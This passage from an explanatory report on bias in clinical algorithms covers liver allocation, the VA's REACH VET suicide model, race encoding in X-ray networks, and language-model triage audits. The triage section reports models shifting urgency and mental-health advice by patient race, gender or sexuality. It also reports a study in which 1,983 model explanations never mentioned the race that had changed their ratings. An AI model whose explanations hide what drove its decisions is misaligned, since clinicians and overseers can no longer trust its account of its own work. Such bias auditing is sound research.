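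The developers of MELD 3.0 considered height but chose sex because its effect seemed larger and more consistent, according to Di Napoli and colleagues. They cite other research suggesting that one or two extra points would be enough to reduce deaths among the shortest candidates. Such points would move short patients up the list but would not make a large liver fit. If size explains most of the remaining transplant gap, a larger bonus for all women would help tall women who do not need it and still leave out short men.

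### Race in other clinical formulas

Beyond the kidney equation, a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from tools that use race, according to KFF's review *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (November 2026).

Delco Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* (2024) reports that a coalition of health systems in the Philadelphia area removed race from four tools. These were the kidney equation, a lung function test, guidelines on anaemia in pregnancy, and a calculator that predicts whether a woman who has had a caesarean can safely give birth vaginally. Older lung formulas assumed that Black and Asian people had smaller lungs, so a reading that would have been a warning sign in a White patient could be treated as normal in a Black or Asian patient. The coalition has also argued for removing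 race from an index that rates the quality of donated kidneys.

Health systems have adopted even the 2021 kidney equation at different speeds, according to *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026). In New York, eight institutions in a similar coalition chose to change their lung function tests, but five of them were still planning the change in 2024, according to DiMe, a digital medicine organisation. CHCF, a California health foundation, attributes delays to divided responsibility, since doctors, software vendors, specialty societies and insurers each control part of the process and none of them can remove a formula alone.

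Race may also still influence decisions after a formula is removed. The New York institutions that reviewed the childbirth calculator found that their doctors rarely used it, but race often influenced the advice they gave women.

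## The US veterans' suicide-risk model

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses a model called REACH VET to find the patients at highest risk of suicide, so that clinicians can offer them more help. Like the transplant formulas, the version used from 2017 to 2025 openly contained terms for protected attributes, in this case sex and race, which raised the scores of men and White patients. But a statistical procedure, rather than a group of doctors, selected these terms from hundreds of candidates.

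### From the score to a phone call

Each month, the VA runs the model on the records of the more than 6 million people who have used its health care in the past two years. The 0.1% of patients with the highest scores at each hospital go on a list. In 2018 the lists included about 6,700 veterans a month, according to the Department of Veterans Affairs' *REACH VET* (2018).

A coordinator has a week to find a suitable clinician for each new person on the list, according to *Veteran Suicide* (2022), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The clinician has another week to check the veteran's records for gaps in care, contact the veteran and discuss options such as mental health appointments. From February 2017 to June 2021, the model flagged 98,814 different veterans, and 76% of them had no earlier warning of high suicide risk in their records. But staff at all seven hospitals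 that GAO interviewed said that most of the flagged veterans were already receiving care there.

Kessler, Hwang and colleagues developed the model in *Developing a practical suicide risk prediction model for targeting high-risk patients* (2017), using records from 2009 to 2011 to compare 6,360 patients who died by suicide with a 1% sample of living patients. They cut the 381 variables in an earlier version to 61 with a penalised regression, which shrinks a model's coefficients and sets the less useful ones to zero. The shorter model predicted suicide about as well as the longer one.

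### The Fuller Project's claims and the variable list

In May 2024 The Fuller Project, a non-profit newsroom that covers women's issues, published an investigation of REACH VET. The Markup carried it as *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help* (2024). Its main claims were that the model favours White men, gives preference to divorced or widowed men but to no group of women, and ignores sexual violence.

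Slides from the Veterans Health Administration (2017), the VA's health system, list every coefficient in the model, so anyone can check these claims. The model adds up the coefficients that apply to a patient, and each coefficient *b* multiplies the patient's predicted odds of suicide by e^*b*.

| Patient's characteristic | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.456 | 1.58 |
| White, compared with non-White | 0.702 | 2.02 |
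| Divorced and male | 0.086 | 1.09 |
| Widowed and male | 0.030 | 1.03 |
| Married | −0.202 | 0.82 |
| Suicide attempt in the past month | 1.112 | 3.04 |
| Left a psychiatric ward in the past month | 1.425 | 4.16 |

The last two rows each combine several terms because an attempt in the past month also counts as one in the past 6 and 18 months. The slides identify the terms for divorced and widowed men only by code, so the sizes given here for those terms are based on the assumption that the codes follow the order of GAO's list.

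The claim about White men is correct. The model gives a White man odds about 3.2 times as high as those of a non-White woman with an otherwise identical record. It also has terms for divorced and widowed men, and no term that applies only to women. But these two terms, which the investigation emphasised, are far smaller than the general term for being male. A divorced woman also scores higher than a married one, because she loses the reduction for being married. Being divorced rather than married raises a woman's odds by 22% and a man's by 33%.

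GAO's list has no variable for military sexual trauma (sexual assault or harassment during service) or violence by a partner. It also omits pregnancy, menopause, gun ownership and sexual orientation, which critics mentioned too. A survivor of sexual violence still gets a higher score for depression or a recent suicide attempt, and a recent attempt counts for more than being male.

Two months earlier, Disabled American Veterans, a veterans' organisation, had warned that the model used retired male servicemembers as its baseline, according to Government Executive's *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women* (2024). This is literally wrong, because the model adds a term for men, which makes the baseline female, and the list has no variable for being retired. The claim is fair only in the looser sense that most of the data came from men.

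The VA declined to give The Fuller Project data on whom the model flagged, but its own researchers had already published a breakdown by sex. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) reports that 2,852 of the 40,816 veterans newly flagged between March 2017 and December 2018 were women, or 7%. The Markup's figures for 2024 imply that women were about 9% of the VA's patients by then, and their share had been growing. Women were therefore probably somewhat under-represented on the list.

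### How a small group's risk factors disappear

A model fitted to a mostly male population can drop a risk factor that matters a great deal to women, because its data include too few women. An invented health system illustrates how this happens.

The system has 900,000 male patients and 100,000 female ones. In one year, 360 of the men and 15 of the women die by suicide. A fifth of each sex is divorced, and a fifth has experienced trauma, independently of divorce. Divorce doubles the risk for men only, and trauma doubles it for women only.

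| | Divorce | Trauma |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among men with and without it | 120 and 240 | 72 and 288 |
| Deaths among women with and without it | 3 and 12 | 5 and 10 |
| Deaths per 100,000 patients with it | 61.5 | 38.5 |
| Deaths per 100,000 patients without it | 31.5 | 37.3 |
| Ratio | 1.95 | 1.03 |

With men and women pooled, divorce still seems to nearly double the risk, but trauma seems to raise it by only 3%. A penalised model would keep divorce and probably drop trauma.

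The developers could instead offer the model a separate term for women with trauma. That stops the men from diluting the effect, but only 15 deaths are left to support the term. A standard measure of how much a term improves the fit is

gain = Σ *O* ln(*O* / *E*),

where *O* is the number of deaths recorded with or without the factor, and *E* is the number expected if the factor made no difference. For divorced men the gain is 120 ln(120/72) + 240 ln(240/288), or about 17.5. For women with trauma it is 5 ln(5/3) + 10 ln(10/12), or about 0.7. One common rule keeps a term only if the gain is more than 1. Under that rule "divorced and male" stays in the model and "trauma and female" does not, although each factor doubles the risk. The gain is 24 times as large for men because 24 times as many men died.

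The cut-off would exclude women with trauma even if the model estimated their risk correctly. In this example, divorced men die at a rate of 66.7 per 100,000 and women with trauma at a rate of 25. If the outreach programme has room for 180,000 people, it will take all the divorced men and nobody else. Restoring the trauma term would correct the estimate for these women from 15 to 25 per 100,000, but they would get onto the list only if trauma multiplied women's risk by more than five.

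### The department's defence

Matthew Miller, the VA's executive director for suicide prevention, told The Fuller Project that the department had considered military sexual trauma along with hundreds of other variables. The department left it out of the model because it was not among the most powerful predictors. Miller said that being a man, and especially a White man, predicted suicide better than the clinical factors known to affect women, and that divorce and widowhood were predictive only for men.

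Male veterans have a higher suicide rate than female veterans. The women's rate rose by 24% between 2020 and 2021, about four times the increase among men, but it remained lower. If the list is meant to find the people most likely to die, this is a good reason for most of those on it to be men. However, the VA does not strictly select the veterans at highest risk, because it applies the cut-off within each hospital. A veteran left off the list at one hospital can have a higher score than someone on the list at another.

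The higher suicide rate among men is a better reason for including sex in the model than for leaving out the missing inputs. Miller judged inputs by how well they predicted suicide across all patients, and the invented example shows how an important risk factor for women can fail that test. He found that divorce did not predict suicide among women, which could mean that divorce has no effect on their risk or that too few women died to detect one.

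According to GAO, the health system has warned that a variable left out of the model may still be related to suicide. The coefficients also do not show what causes suicide. For example, homelessness has a negative coefficient (−0.12), presumably because other inputs already account for most of the risk that homeless veterans face.

Military sexual trauma is also less specific to women than the dispute suggests. In *Predictors of non-fatal suicide attempts among Veterans Health Administration* (Hein et al., 2024), 32.4% of women patients and 1.9% of men patients reported it. Among about 800,000 women and 8.2 million men, that would be roughly 260,000 women and 160,000 men. RAND's *Suicide Among Veterans* reports elevated suicide rates among patients who report such trauma. Adding the variable might still not improve the model, which may already capture much of the same risk through depression,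 psychiatric admissions and earlier attempts.

In *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*, Meerwijk, Finlay and Harris (2025) found little benefit from tailoring the model to another small group, veterans involved with the criminal justice system, who made up about 42,000 of nearly 7 million patients. They trained the models to predict suicide attempts as well as deaths. Among veterans in this group flagged by a model fitted to all patients, 11.7% attempted suicide or died by it within 30 days. The figure was 12.4% with a model fitted to the group alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding predictors that clinicians had recommended, such as family discord and severe pain, lowered the figure to 12.1%.

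This result may not apply to women. Veterans in legal trouble made up less than 1% of patients but almost 10% of those flagged by the general model, so it already flagged many of them.

### REACH VET 2.0

The Markup (2024) reported that Senator Jon Tester introduced a bill in autumn 2024 that would have forced the VA to overhaul the model. The department was already working on a new version, which it put into use in June 2025, according to McCarthy in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*.

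*Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that REACH VET 2.0 adds military sexual trauma and violence by a partner as risk factors and removes race and ethnicity. Reports of the change do not mention removing sex as a factor, so the model may still give men higher scores for being men.

*Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*, a summary from the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describes a much larger model. Its developers used 650 predictors and data on more than 7 million veterans from 2016 to 2019. Some of the predictors describe the area where a veteran lives and can act as proxies for race, so removing the race terms may not have removed all of their effect.

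The summary reports "equitable performance across demographic groups" for the new model but gives no figures. Equal accuracy for men and women would not mean that more women are now on the list. The new trauma variable should help some women, because a much larger share of women than of men report such trauma. How many it helps depends on the variable's weight and on how close the women's scores already were to the cut-off.

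### Whether the outreach prevents deaths

Missing a patient does more harm if the outreach works. To study whether it does, McCarthy and colleagues applied the model to records from 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed, to find the people it would have flagged. They compared these people with those flagged in 2017 and 2018. To allow for other changes between the two periods, they also followed patients whose scores were just too low for the list. The table shows suicides within six months.

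| | Highest 0.1% of scores | Next 0.2% of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | 92 of 36,602 (0.25%) | 86 of 47,110 (0.18%) |
| With the programme | 84 of 30,288 (0.28%) | 60 of 38,515 (0.16%) |

The rate among flagged patients did not fall, and the adjusted difference was not statistically significant. The study was too small to rule out a benefit. Its confidence interval includes both a reduction of about a quarter and a large increase. The researchers calculated that detecting a 10% reduction would take at least 430,598 observations, nearly three times as many as they had. According to McCarthy's slides, a 2025 follow-up study again found no effect on mortality.

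The evidence for other benefits is better. Flagged patients completed slightly more appointments and had fewer psychiatric admissions than expected from the comparison. The share with a documented suicide attempt fell by 2 percentage points more than expected, or 5 points more after adjustment for age and sex. The gap between these estimates makes the size of the effect uncertain, and the programme did not assign patients at random.

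The list also misses most of the patients who die by suicide, whatever their sex. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* (Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk, 2025) applied the original model to five months of 2018. The 6,276 flagged patients, those with the highest scores, were about 19 times as likely to die by suicide as the others, but they accounted for only 3.4 (1.9%) of the 179 suicides in an average month.

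On this evidence, a woman the model wrongly passes over loses a review of her care and some extra support, and perhaps some protection against a suicide attempt. She should still get the suicide-risk screening that the VA gives all its patients at least once a year. McCarthy and colleagues adjusted for sex but did not report the programme's effects on women separately. In 2022 GAO listed two VA studies in progress that would compare the model's accuracy and the programme's effects by age, sex and race.

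## Chest X-ray and emergency triage models

REACH VET's published coefficients show how much being White raised a veteran's score. A neural network that reads X-rays receives only an image and has no coefficient for race, so researchers have had to devise other tests of whether race affects its diagnoses. The image models they tested are research models. The triage studies mostly test general-purpose language models, but one tests a medical tool that US doctors use every day.

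### Recognising race in an X-ray

Radiologists cannot normally tell a patient's race from an X-ray, but neural networks can. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained networks on scans labelled with patients' self-reported race. Their paper, *Reading Race*, is a preprint of the study usually cited as Gichoya and colleagues (2022). The table gives the AUC for identifying Black patients, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

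| Information used to predict race | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from the hospital that supplied the training data | 0.95–0.99 |
| Chest X-rays from other hospitals | 0.96–0.98 |
| Mammograms | 0.84 |
| Internal values of a network trained only to detect disease | 0.86 |
| Body mass index alone | 0.52–0.55 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Recorded diseases alone | 0.57–0.61 |
| Chest X-rays with bone density information removed | 0.94–0.96 |

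Body size, breast density and patterns of disease predicted race poorly, so none of them explains how the networks could predict it. The networks also performed well at other hospitals, so a local marker, such as the metal token in the pneumonia study, is an unlikely explanation. They could still predict race when the images were cropped or blurred.

The researchers removed the disease detector's final layer, froze the rest of the network and trained a new final layer to predict race. The new layer did so with an AUC of 0.86, which means the network had encoded race without being trained to. If such a network misdiagnosed Black patients because of their race, a radiologist looking at the same images could not tell. But the experiment does not show that the network's diagnoses depended on race.

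### Patients wrongly labelled healthy

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained models on three large collections of chest X-rays, and on all three combined. The models wrongly labelled ill patients as healthy more often in groups the researchers describe as under-served, including women, Black patients and poorer patients. This error could delay treatment.

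*Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022) sets out the main objection, which is that data like these cannot distinguish a fault in the model from a fault in the data. It does not argue that the models were fair. Software had produced the disease labels from radiologists' written reports. When researchers checked some of these labels against radiologists' own annotations in CheXpert, a collection from Stanford, the F1 score for "no finding" was as low as 0.76 (1 is perfect). Some subgroups were also small.

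Even with perfect labels, a model can miss more illness in one group while applying the same rule to everyone. Suppose that in every group, 90% of patients with clear signs on an X-ray are ill, and 10% of those with faint signs are. A model labels everyone with clear signs ill and everyone else healthy.

| | Patients with clear signs | Patients with faint signs | Ill patients | Ill patients missed |
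|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 500 | 500 | 500 | 50 (10%) |
| Group B | 100 | 900 | 180 | 90 (50%) |

The model applies the same rule to both groups, and no other rule based on these signs would be right more often. It misses a larger share of the illness in Group B because illness there more often produces only faint signs. Pfohl and colleagues show more generally that the best possible model often has unequal error rates when groups differ in their illnesses or in how those illnesses appear.

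A comparison with doctors provides some evidence that such differences are not the whole explanation. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tests a newer model, trained on images and text, on five international collections of chest X-rays. The model missed more illness in women, younger patients and Black patients, and its gaps between groups were consistently larger than those of board-certified radiologists. If faint signs alone caused the gaps, radiologists should have had similar ones. But the comparison does not show that the model missed these illnesses because it recognised race.

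### The shortcut test

Brown and colleagues devised a more direct test. They changed how strongly a model encoded an attribute and measured whether its fairness changed too. For race, the method has five steps:

1. Give the disease model a second output that predicts race, and let both outputs share the same internal values.
2. Train many versions. During training, adjust the shared part of the network by the change that would improve diagnosis plus λ times the change that would improve the prediction of race.
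3. Vary λ between versions. A positive λ makes the network encode race more strongly, while a negative one pushes it to discard the information.
4. Freeze each version and measure how well a simple model can recover race from its internal values.
5. Test whether the versions that encode race more strongly also have larger gaps in error rates between groups.

The researchers trained five versions of the model at each of 25 values of λ. They summarised the results with a rank correlation, which is 1 if stronger encoding always goes with greater unfairness and 0 if there is no consistent relationship. Their age results appear in the table with the sign reversed, so that a positive number always means encoding and unfairness rise together.

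| Diagnosis | Attribute | Training data | Correlation | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs | Age | Original | 0.224 | Yes |
| Fluid around the lungs | Age | Altered to make ill patients about 11 years older on average | 0.668 | Yes |
| Fluid around the lungs | Age | Altered to balance the ages of ill and healthy patients | −0.116 | No |
| Enlarged heart | Race | Original | 0.469 | Yes |
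| Acne | Age | Original | 0.177 | No |

The first three rows report checks of the method itself. Strengthening the link between age and illness in the training data also strengthened the relationship between encoding and unfairness, and balancing the ages removed that relationship.

For enlarged hearts, versions of the model that encoded race more strongly tended to be less fair between Black and White patients. Some versions were fairer than the original model and just as accurate. This fits Brown and colleagues' definition of a shortcut, since the influence of race reduced fairness without considerably improving performance. It is stronger evidence of a shortcut than an accuracy gap because the researchers changed how strongly the model encoded race and observed the effect on fairness.

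The figure of 0.469 measures how consistently encoding and unfairness rose together across the versions. It does not mean that race caused 47% of the unfairness, and Brown and colleagues note that their test does not measure the size of the harm. The experiment also covered only one diagnosis and used CheXpert, whose labels come from the same error-prone software. It shows that this way of training a model can produce a shortcut based on race. That is a reason to test commercial products for the fault, but it does not establish that any of them has it.

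### Why encoding an attribute is not the same as using it

The acne model encoded age strongly and worked less well for older patients. Acne patients in the training data were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. Changing how strongly the model encoded age had no statistically significant effect on its fairness, although these age differences would normally suggest a shortcut. Brown and colleagues suggest other explanations for the worse performance, such as too few examples of older people with acne, or acne looking different at that age.

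This result does not rule out a weak shortcut. The correlation of 0.177 is only slightly below the 0.224 that was treated as evidence of a shortcut in the lung model. Statistical significance also depends on how many versions the researchers train, so a larger experiment might have detected an effect.

Brown and colleagues compared lung models trained on balanced data with others trained on skewed data, selecting only models from which age could be recovered with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age in the models trained on balanced data and by 47% in those trained on skewed data. The two sets encoded age about equally strongly but differed greatly in fairness, so an auditor who measured only the encoding could not have told them apart.

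### Brain scans with skewed training data

In *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, researchers created a shortcut on purpose. They first confirmed that networks could identify sex and race from brain scans. They then trained models to detect Alzheimer's disease, using data in which most patients with the disease belonged to one group and most healthy people to the other. On scans with the opposite pattern, the models' performance fell markedly when the imbalance was by sex and less when it was by race.

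The team also ranked the brain regions that each model relied on. If skewed data had taught a model to use sex, the regions that gained importance should be the ones that a separate sex classifier relied on. For one type of network, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.59 in two tests of sex but only 0.32 in the test of race. For the other, they were 0.66 and 0.67 for sex and 0.08 for race.

These correlations overstate the similarity because the researchers calculated both sets of changes by subtracting the rankings of the same baseline model, so any chance variation in that baseline appears in both sets. When they ran a further test to allow for this, the result of one of the sex experiments was significant for both types of network, but the result of the race experiment was significant for only one type.

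The evidence about race is weak mainly because the dataset used for diagnosis had scans from only 85 Black people. The researchers could not make the racial imbalance as severe as the one by sex, so the smaller drop for race does not show that models are less likely to use it. Because they skewed the data deliberately, the experiment shows what such data can do to a model, but not how common the problem is.

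Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) extended the ranking method in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* and applied it to sex in chest X-rays. They narrowed the performance gaps between groups without retraining the model by reducing the influence of the regions the method identified.

### Fairness at a second hospital

Removing a shortcut at one hospital may not help patients at another. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston for four diagnostic tasks, using several methods intended to improve fairness. They tested the models on other scans from Boston and on collections from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam.

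In Boston, models that encoded an attribute more strongly had larger gaps in missed illness. The correlation was 0.71 for race in detecting fluid around the lungs. Unlike Brown and colleagues, the team compared models that differed in their general training settings, so something other than the encoding could have affected fairness. The two studies are compatible, because encoding can track unfairness among models trained on the same data but predict it poorly when the data differ.

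Several of the methods reduced the gaps in Boston with little loss of overall accuracy. But models with more equal error rates for "no finding" also tended to be less equally calibrated across groups, so the same score was less reliable for some patients than for others.

The improvements often failed to carry over to the other collections. The researchers examined 16 combinations of a diagnostic task and an attribute. In five, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, fairness in Boston had only a weak positive correlation with fairness elsewhere.

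For example, one model trained in California wrongly labelled ill women and ill men healthy at almost the same rate in its original setting. On the Boston scans, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

Yang and colleagues found that choosing the model that encoded the least about an attribute gave smaller gaps outside Boston, on average, than choosing the model that was fairest in Boston. They report a *p*-value of about 10⁻⁹³, but they seem to have calculated it from 1,000 random resamplings of the same 42 comparisons, which would greatly exaggerate the certainty. The evidence is also weaker for race than for sex and age, because only the Boston and California collections recorded race.

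A hospital would therefore need to test a product on its own patients, even if the developer had shown it to be fair elsewhere. Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require developers to validate medical AI on outside data.

### Changing the patient's label in triage

Emergency departments use triage to decide which patients need attention first. A language model can triage patients from written descriptions, so paired audits like those in hiring are much easier to run here than with X-rays.

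Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, wrote 500 emergency cases with the help of a language model. They presented each case once without a social label and once with each of 23 labels, such as "Black", "high-income" or "unhoused". Nine other models decided whether the case was urgent, what tests and treatment the patient needed, and whether to assess the patient's mental health.

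The effect on triage was small. Across all nine models, describing a patient as Black, Native American, unhoused or transgender raised the chance of an "urgent" rating by 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points. Effects on the mental health question were much larger. Depending on the model, the average difference between labelled and unlabelled patients was 0.7% to 2.3% of the scale for triage and 2.2% to 25% for mental health.

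The published version of the study was larger, with 1,000 cases, 32 patient backgrounds and more than 1.7 million answers, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports, in its summary of the results, that the models recommended a mental health assessment about six to seven times as often for patients labelled as gay, bisexual, transgender or another sexual or gender minority as for others. The patterns appeared in all nine models and remained after the researchers corrected for the large number of comparisons.

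Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, repeated the test with the newer GPT-5 and found no improvement over GPT-4o. GPT-5 recommended a mental health assessment in every case for several sexual and gender minority labels, whereas GPT-4o recommended one in 41% to 73% of cases for similar groups.

*Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* applies the method to OpenEvidence, which bases its answers on medical literature and is used daily by tens of thousands of US doctors. Its decisions on triage, testing and treatment were consistent across labels. But it recommended a mental health assessment for 78% to 87% of patients described as unhoused and 47% of Black transgender women, compared with 9% of patients without a label. The test used 100 invented cases, so it does not show how often doctors followed such advice or whether any patients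 were harmed.

### Young women and emergency care

Gender can have a much larger effect on triage than race did in these tests. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) gives three models the same neurological symptoms and changes only the patient's gender and age. The table shows how often each model recommended emergency care.

| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
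|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23% | 97% | 67% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| Man, 38 | 33% | 100% | 93% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73% |
| Gender not stated, 38 | 17% | 100% | 100% |

The gap disappeared at age 65. The models rated the symptoms about equally severe for everyone but tended to give men and women different diagnoses, which led to different advice. Each percentage comes from 30 answers to the same description, so the experiment measures the gap precisely for one set of symptoms but cannot show how often similar gaps occur.

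### Teams of models and the 57 of 60 runs

Some developers have several copies of a model discuss a case before answering, hoping the copies will correct each other's mistakes. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested whether such teams also correct racial differences. They took 120 real emergency cases and changed only the patient's stated race. Each team had five copies of the same model, which rated the case separately, discussed it over two rounds and then agreed on a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

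Before any discussion, changing "White" to "Black" left the rating unchanged about 92% of the time. Across the five models, the change made the rating more urgent in 462 of 7,200 comparisons and less urgent in 112.

The researchers then tried four ways of organising the discussion, running each three times with each of five models, for a total of 60 runs through the full set of cases. In 57 runs, the average rating was more urgent for the Black versions than for the White ones, and in the other three the averages were equal.

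The average gap ranged from about 0.02 to 0.07 of a triage level, depending on the model and the type of discussion, so the teams did not necessarily rate every Black patient as more urgent in those 57 runs. A gap of 0.05 would arise if a team rated the Black version one level more urgent in 6 of the 120 cases and rated both versions the same in the other 114.

The 60 runs are also not independent, because they all used the same cases and each model was used in 12 runs. A few unusual cases could have influenced many runs. Still, the results went in the same direction for all five models, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the pattern in this set of patients.

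Discussion did not remove the difference, and most attempts to correct it also failed. Telling the team to be fair in its final decision and removing every mention of race at that stage each had little effect, because the earlier ratings already reflected race. Asking each copy to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and discussion. In a further experiment, two of the models explained their ratings. In cases where the team's decisions differed, none of the 1,983 explanations mentioned race.

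*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) reports more even results. In one model, adding the label "White" changed 4.8% of triage ratings and adding "Black" changed 4.3%. Both labels lowered the urgency rating more often than they raised it, "White" slightly more so. The direction matches Wang and colleagues' study, but a difference this small could easily be chance.

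### Whether greater urgency harms patients

A more urgent rating can help the patient who receives it. Wang and colleagues compared the models' ratings with the triage levels in the hospital records for 60 of the cases. The models tended to rate patients as less urgent than the hospital had, so raising the urgency of the Black versions made the ratings slightly more accurate in four of the five models. If hospital staff had themselves underestimated how urgently Black patients needed care, the higher ratings would be more valuable than this comparison suggests.

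But triage sets an order, so moving one patient forward makes someone else wait longer. Wang and colleagues therefore regard the difference as a harm whichever group it favours, since patients with the same symptoms receive different priority because of a label. They add that unnecessary tests and admissions also carry risks. The average shift in their experiment was small, however, and nobody has measured its effect on waiting times, because the teams were built only for research.

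The models might instead be using race legitimately, as information about risk. For that to be true, race would have to help predict how urgently a patient needs care even when the symptoms, history and vital signs are known. The paired audits cannot test this because both versions of a case describe the same real patient and share the same recorded triage level, so race cannot improve the prediction. To test it, researchers would have to compare the later outcomes of real Black and White patients whose records looked alike at triage.

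An audit described in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) took patients' outcomes into account. It found that mentioning homelessness, age, substance use, psychiatric history or frequent visits changed priorities in harmful ways, but found no such harm from mentioning race, language or insurance. This suggests that tests limited to race and gender can miss the most harmful labels.

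The defence is more plausible for gender, because some diseases are more common in young women and others in young men. A model could reasonably suggest different diagnoses for men and women with the same neurological symptoms. Sending 97% of the men and 7% of the women to emergency care would be harder to justify, since a less likely diagnosis may still be dangerous enough to rule out at once.

Higher rates of depression among some groups might likewise justify somewhat more mental health screening. But Omar and colleagues had two doctors review cases in which at least five of the nine models had recommended a mental health assessment only after a label was added, and neither doctor found a clinical reason for one. One patient was a 45-year-old with back pain after lifting a heavy box. The researchers warn that such recommendations can stigmatise patients and lead doctors to attribute a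 physical illness to a psychological cause, so patients can get less of the care they need.

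## Whether a model should be blind to gender and race

The organisations in the earlier cases corrected their systems in ways that seem to contradict each other. The US transplant network barred race from its kidney estimates and then added sex to its liver score. LinkedIn kept its scores and re-ordered the candidates, while the researchers who studied the extra-care score worked with its manufacturer to test a different prediction target. These corrections reflect four approaches: blind the model to gender and race, give it both explicitly, require its results to meet a standard for each group, or train it to predict something else. An organisation can combine some of them, for example by changing the target and including gender as an input.

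### Arguments for blinding

People do not choose their race or gender, so an applicant or patient can reasonably ask to be judged on their own record instead of their group's average. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* describes this concern in medicine as one about racial profiling. The kidney multiplier, for example, raised the estimate by the same proportion for slightly built and muscular Black men.

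Race is also a poor biological category, because it is a social classification and people of very different ancestry can tick the same box. In Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), a doctor who supports new race-neutral guidelines on heart disease describes software that required an answer to "Black, White, or other?" before it would calculate a patient's risk, so the doctor had to ask the patient or guess.

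Those two methods can give different answers, and they may not measure the same thing. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024) gives the example of psychosis. The race a patient identifies with is a known risk factor for a first episode, apparently because of discrimination the patient has experienced. A record of the patient's appearance does not capture that experience, so a model that used the record could give misleading results.

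Using race in a formula may also entrench reliance on it. *The Neutrality Fallacy* notes that medical professionals often assume a correlation between race and illness is biological when its causes are social, and that formulas with race terms reinforce this belief. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* likewise warns of harmful stereotypes. A doctor who has learned from a formula that Black bodies are different may apply that idea to unrelated decisions. Researchers also have less reason to look for the measurement a race term stands in for if the term works tolerably well.

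Supporters of blinding can do more than delete the attribute. They can retrain the model without it, as was done for the 2021 kidney equation, and add better measurements of whatever race was standing in for.

### What blinding can get wrong

The economist Charles Manski disputes the argument from biology. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) explains that prediction requires only a statistical association, whatever its cause. A postcode is not biological either, but it can help predict illness. This is a good answer to the claim that a social category cannot be a useful input, but it does not address the worry about entrenchment, which concerns what people come to believe when they use the formula.

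The argument about individual judgement also has a weakness, because a blind model still judges people by the average for everyone with the same recorded inputs. Withholding gender means that this average combines women and men. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* illustrates this with COMPAS, a score from 1 to 10 that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In Broward County, Florida, women with a score of 7 reoffended less than 50% of the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. A judge who treated equal scores equally would therefore be too harsh on women, and Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women for this reason.

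Blinding a model can hurt a different group from the one people expect. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examined 79,251 loans from a US online platform whose model used neither race nor gender. If the platform had priced risk accurately, loans to each group should have been about equally profitable. Loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%, which suggests that women paid too much for the risk they posed. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, so Black borrowers seem to have paid too little.

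The researchers traced these gaps to a blind model that overestimated women's risk and underestimated Black borrowers' risk. Letting the model use gender and race would correct the errors, but it would make loans cheaper for women and more expensive for Black borrowers. The evidence is limited because the platform had to estimate gender and race from names and locations, and because the researchers tested a model they had trained on the same inputs, as the platform withheld its own risk score.

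Blinding may also be incomplete, as the résumé and X-ray experiments showed. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* favours ending race-based medicine but accepts that an algorithm can worsen disparities without using race. Still, removing racial information can work quite well where most of it comes from explicit mentions. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) tests software that removes racial information from the case reports prosecutors read before deciding on charges. The software made race much harder to predict, especially from reports that had contained strong clues. Predictions from the edited reports were about as accurate as the weak guess a prosecutor could make anyway from basic facts about the case.

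### Why a model that sees race can serve both accuracy and equity

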